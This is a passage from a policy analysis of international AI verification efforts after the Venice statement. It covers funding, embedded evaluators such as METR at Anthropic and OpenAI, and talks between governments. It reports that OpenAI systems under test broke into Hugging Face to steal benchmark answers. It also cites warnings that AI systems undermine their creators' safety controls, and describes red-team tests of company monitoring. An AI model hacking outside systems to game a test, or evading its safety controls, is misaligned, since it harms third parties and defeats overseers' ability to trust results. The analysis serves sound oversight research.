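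The Singapore reports also have the clearest personal links to Venice. At least four of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee (Bengio, Russell, Xue and Zhang) had taken part there. Yao joined them on the 2026 steering committee, and people from the Safe AI Forum contributed to both reports. The 2026 contributors also included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, none of which had employees among the Venice signatories. They all contributed as individuals.

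The study by Harack and colleagues has a documented link to the Venice organisers, because one co-author, Isabella Duan, worked for the Safe AI Forum. The other surveys, the MIRI draft, the current-sensor experiment and the two papers led by Cankaya list no authors affiliated with the organisers. Baker's report also seems unlikely to have originated in Venice, because Wasil and colleagues were already referring to it as forthcoming in August 2024. An overlap in people does not show that the Venice statement prompted the work.

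The 2026 report also calls for checks that the Venice signatories did not mention. Developers now use their own AI systems to run safety tests and supervise other models, often before the public or any regulator has seen those systems. The report calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy, and for secure channels through which outside authorities could monitor how companies use their most capable models internally.

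## Funding, access to developers and government action since 2024

Verification research needs funding, and testing the results on real models needs the cooperation of the companies that own them. The Venice signatories proposed a source of funding but didn't say how to get companies to cooperate. Over the next two years, outsiders made more progress in getting access to models than in getting funding.

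### Money

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) maps who pays for research on AI safety and cybersecurity. It lists no fund with the name proposed at Venice, and none through which many governments and philanthropists jointly pay for verification research. The map is only illustrative, so it might omit a small fund, but a fund on the scale the signatories wanted would be hard to overlook.

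Longview Philanthropy, a funder based in Britain, came closest to the subject of the Venice proposal, offering $2 million to $10 million for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms for AI chips. It wanted designs usable within one to five years, preferably on existing NVIDIA chips, and offered to pay people to attack the designs. It also considered seeding a new organisation that would spend two to three years building a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case.

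Longview wanted to enforce export controls and prevent the theft of models, as well as verify international agreements. The call asked for a system that could locate a chip to within about 100 to 500 kilometres, and for chips that slow down without a valid licence, so that the authorities could refuse licences to chips in restricted countries. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a verification device from the same programme. Longview also doubted that such devices could stop a rival state that didn't mind getting caught, but expected them to work better against one that wanted to cheat in secret.

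Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending more, but on a less closely related problem. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme to help AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust. Between £2 million and £3 million, or 4 to 6 per cent of the budget, would fund a research centre on physical security, including tamper-resistant sensors and ways to confirm that a sensor reading is authentic. Inspectors monitoring a data centre could use both. ARIA may also fund smaller projects in the same area.

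ARIA requires grant holders to release their software under open-source licences and plans a public contest in which teams try to make each other's agents break their security rules. Both practices resemble the open stress-testing that the Venice signatories wanted. But ARIA mainly funds people based in Britain, and foreign groups must explain how their work would benefit the programme there.

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, is the closest in form to the Venice proposal. The Paris Peace Forum calls it the first pooled international fund of its kind. Its backers include OpenAI, and the longer Venice passage on the funds seems to allow such contributions from developers. The project focuses on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Success at that would not by itself let an outsider confirm what a developer had done.

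The Venice signatories wanted their funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that philanthropists give about $1 to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, or 0.25%. The Forum's own figures imply an even smaller share. It puts philanthropic funding at about $200 million a year and investment in capabilities at hundreds of billions, but a ratio of 1 to 400 would require investment of only $80 billion. If investment were $200 billion, the share would be 0.1%.

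The estimate excludes public money and the companies' spending on their own safety research. But even if governments matched the philanthropic funding, the total would be only 0.2% of $200 billion, and verification would account for just part of it. Longview's maximum of $10 million equals 5% of one year's philanthropic funding for safety and security.

The Forum argues that for research that falls between AI safety and cybersecurity, the way funders divide the money is a bigger problem than the amount. Verification has a similar difficulty. Longview noted that specialists in hardware security, cryptography and AI safety rarely work together, and offered to pay for workshops where they could meet.

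A small number of funders, mostly American and British, support most AI safety research, and no Chinese funder appears on the Forum's map. Relying on so few funders is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and its grantees suddenly lost their support. Funding from donors in many countries, as proposed at Venice, would protect researchers from such a shock.

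The Safe AI Forum also helps train researchers through MATS, a fellowship programme whose *Safe AI Forum* page lists verification mechanisms among the topics fellows may study.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often had limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In May 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research warned that governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access.

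In the summer of 2026, OpenAI systems under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the incident to its own testing, *Fortune* (2026) reported in July. *Fortune* also described a letter from AI company staff that called for tools built with international coordination. It reported that the companies feared losing ground if they slowed down alone, and wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify that everyone was slowing down. In 2024, Matt Sheehan had described the same fear between the United States and China.

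In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. On 18 September, more than 100 AI experts and evaluators published an open letter on the conditions such teams would need. International Business Times' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026) reports that they asked for genuine independence, deep access to the most advanced systems, and protection from retaliation for unfavourable findings.

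Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, but Anthropic also decides what information belongs in those categories.

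Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes mentions no fee for METR's work. The nonprofit reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. But Anthropic provides the team's workspace and equipment.

Anthropic also redacted more when it gave reviewers deeper access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Older terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied much more confidential material, then redacted most of the evidence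 that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under the Venice proposals, a model that crossed such a threshold would need a safety case, but METR had no power to demand one.

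OpenAI, which had supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, adopted a similar arrangement in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Agreeing the scope in advance gives OpenAI some influence over which questions the assessors investigate.

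Those terms do not settle who should pay for embedded assessors in the long run. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the assessors, including with funding. Public money would bring the arrangement closer to what the Venice signatories wanted, as long as the company did not choose who received it.

Some of METR's work already resembles the checks on precautions that the signatories wanted states to be able to make. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR described a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both tests found previously unknown vulnerabilities and gave much stronger evidence of how well the monitoring worked than a company's own assurance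 would.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR had too few staff and close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

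Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its October terms. The lack of a veto in those terms is an improvement, but the objection about authority still applies. The Paris Peace Forum notes that independent researchers generally depend on access that developers can withdraw. By the Venice standard, METR controls its conclusions but not fully its access or the evidence it can publish. The Chinese government would have to trust an American nonprofit's account of secret documents at an American company, whereas the Venice signatories had asked for methods that would make such trust unnecessary.

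Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, questioned whether verification was the right task yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about loss of control were too vague to verify or disprove. She wanted outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists could judge it. She accepted that companies would need some redactions, but those in METR's November assessment left outsiders far from able to judge the evidence themselves.

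Her criticism applies more to checking today's claims than to developing methods for the future. The safety cases proposed at Venice would force companies to make more precise claims, but outsiders would then face another obstacle. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which companies guard closely.

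A proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts assess whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that the bill would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and auditors into the field. Such a market could increase the number of qualified evaluators, but they might still depend on a few large clients.

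### Later dialogues and talks between governments

At the fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The 2024 Beijing statement had also proposed measures to keep AI systems from crossing its red lines. The Shanghai meeting focused on deception, and signatories of its statement warned that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls. If they are right, safety test results are harder to trust and red lines are harder to verify.

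IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines and safer ways of building AI. A fund for verification research is not among them. The participants presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The signatories included Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body.

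The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, discussed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and countries' capacity to test models themselves. Several governments expanded that capacity over the following months. The Paris Peace Forum reports that Germany approved an AI security institute in June. That month, a US executive order created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. In July, the European Commission announced plans for its own evaluation capacity, noting that most external evaluation of advanced models took place outside the EU.

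A government that tests models itself relies less on the developer's claims, but its rivals still have to trust what it tells them, especially if it keeps the results secret. Shared methods would help a little by making published results easier to compare. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) offers guidance on the automated evaluation of language models, which could help countries run similar tests but would not prove that another country ran them honestly.

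After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the emergency cooperation that the Venice signatories wanted. It could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it gives neither a way to check what the other reports.

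Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026) writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these accounts describes a way to check compliance. An inspector would first need a written rule defining what counts as human involvement.

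Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

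Independent checks are the part of the plan closest to the Venice research proposal. The plan names them as a goal, which leaves open what inspectors may examine and how a state can protect its secrets during an inspection. British law may not provide an early example either. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.
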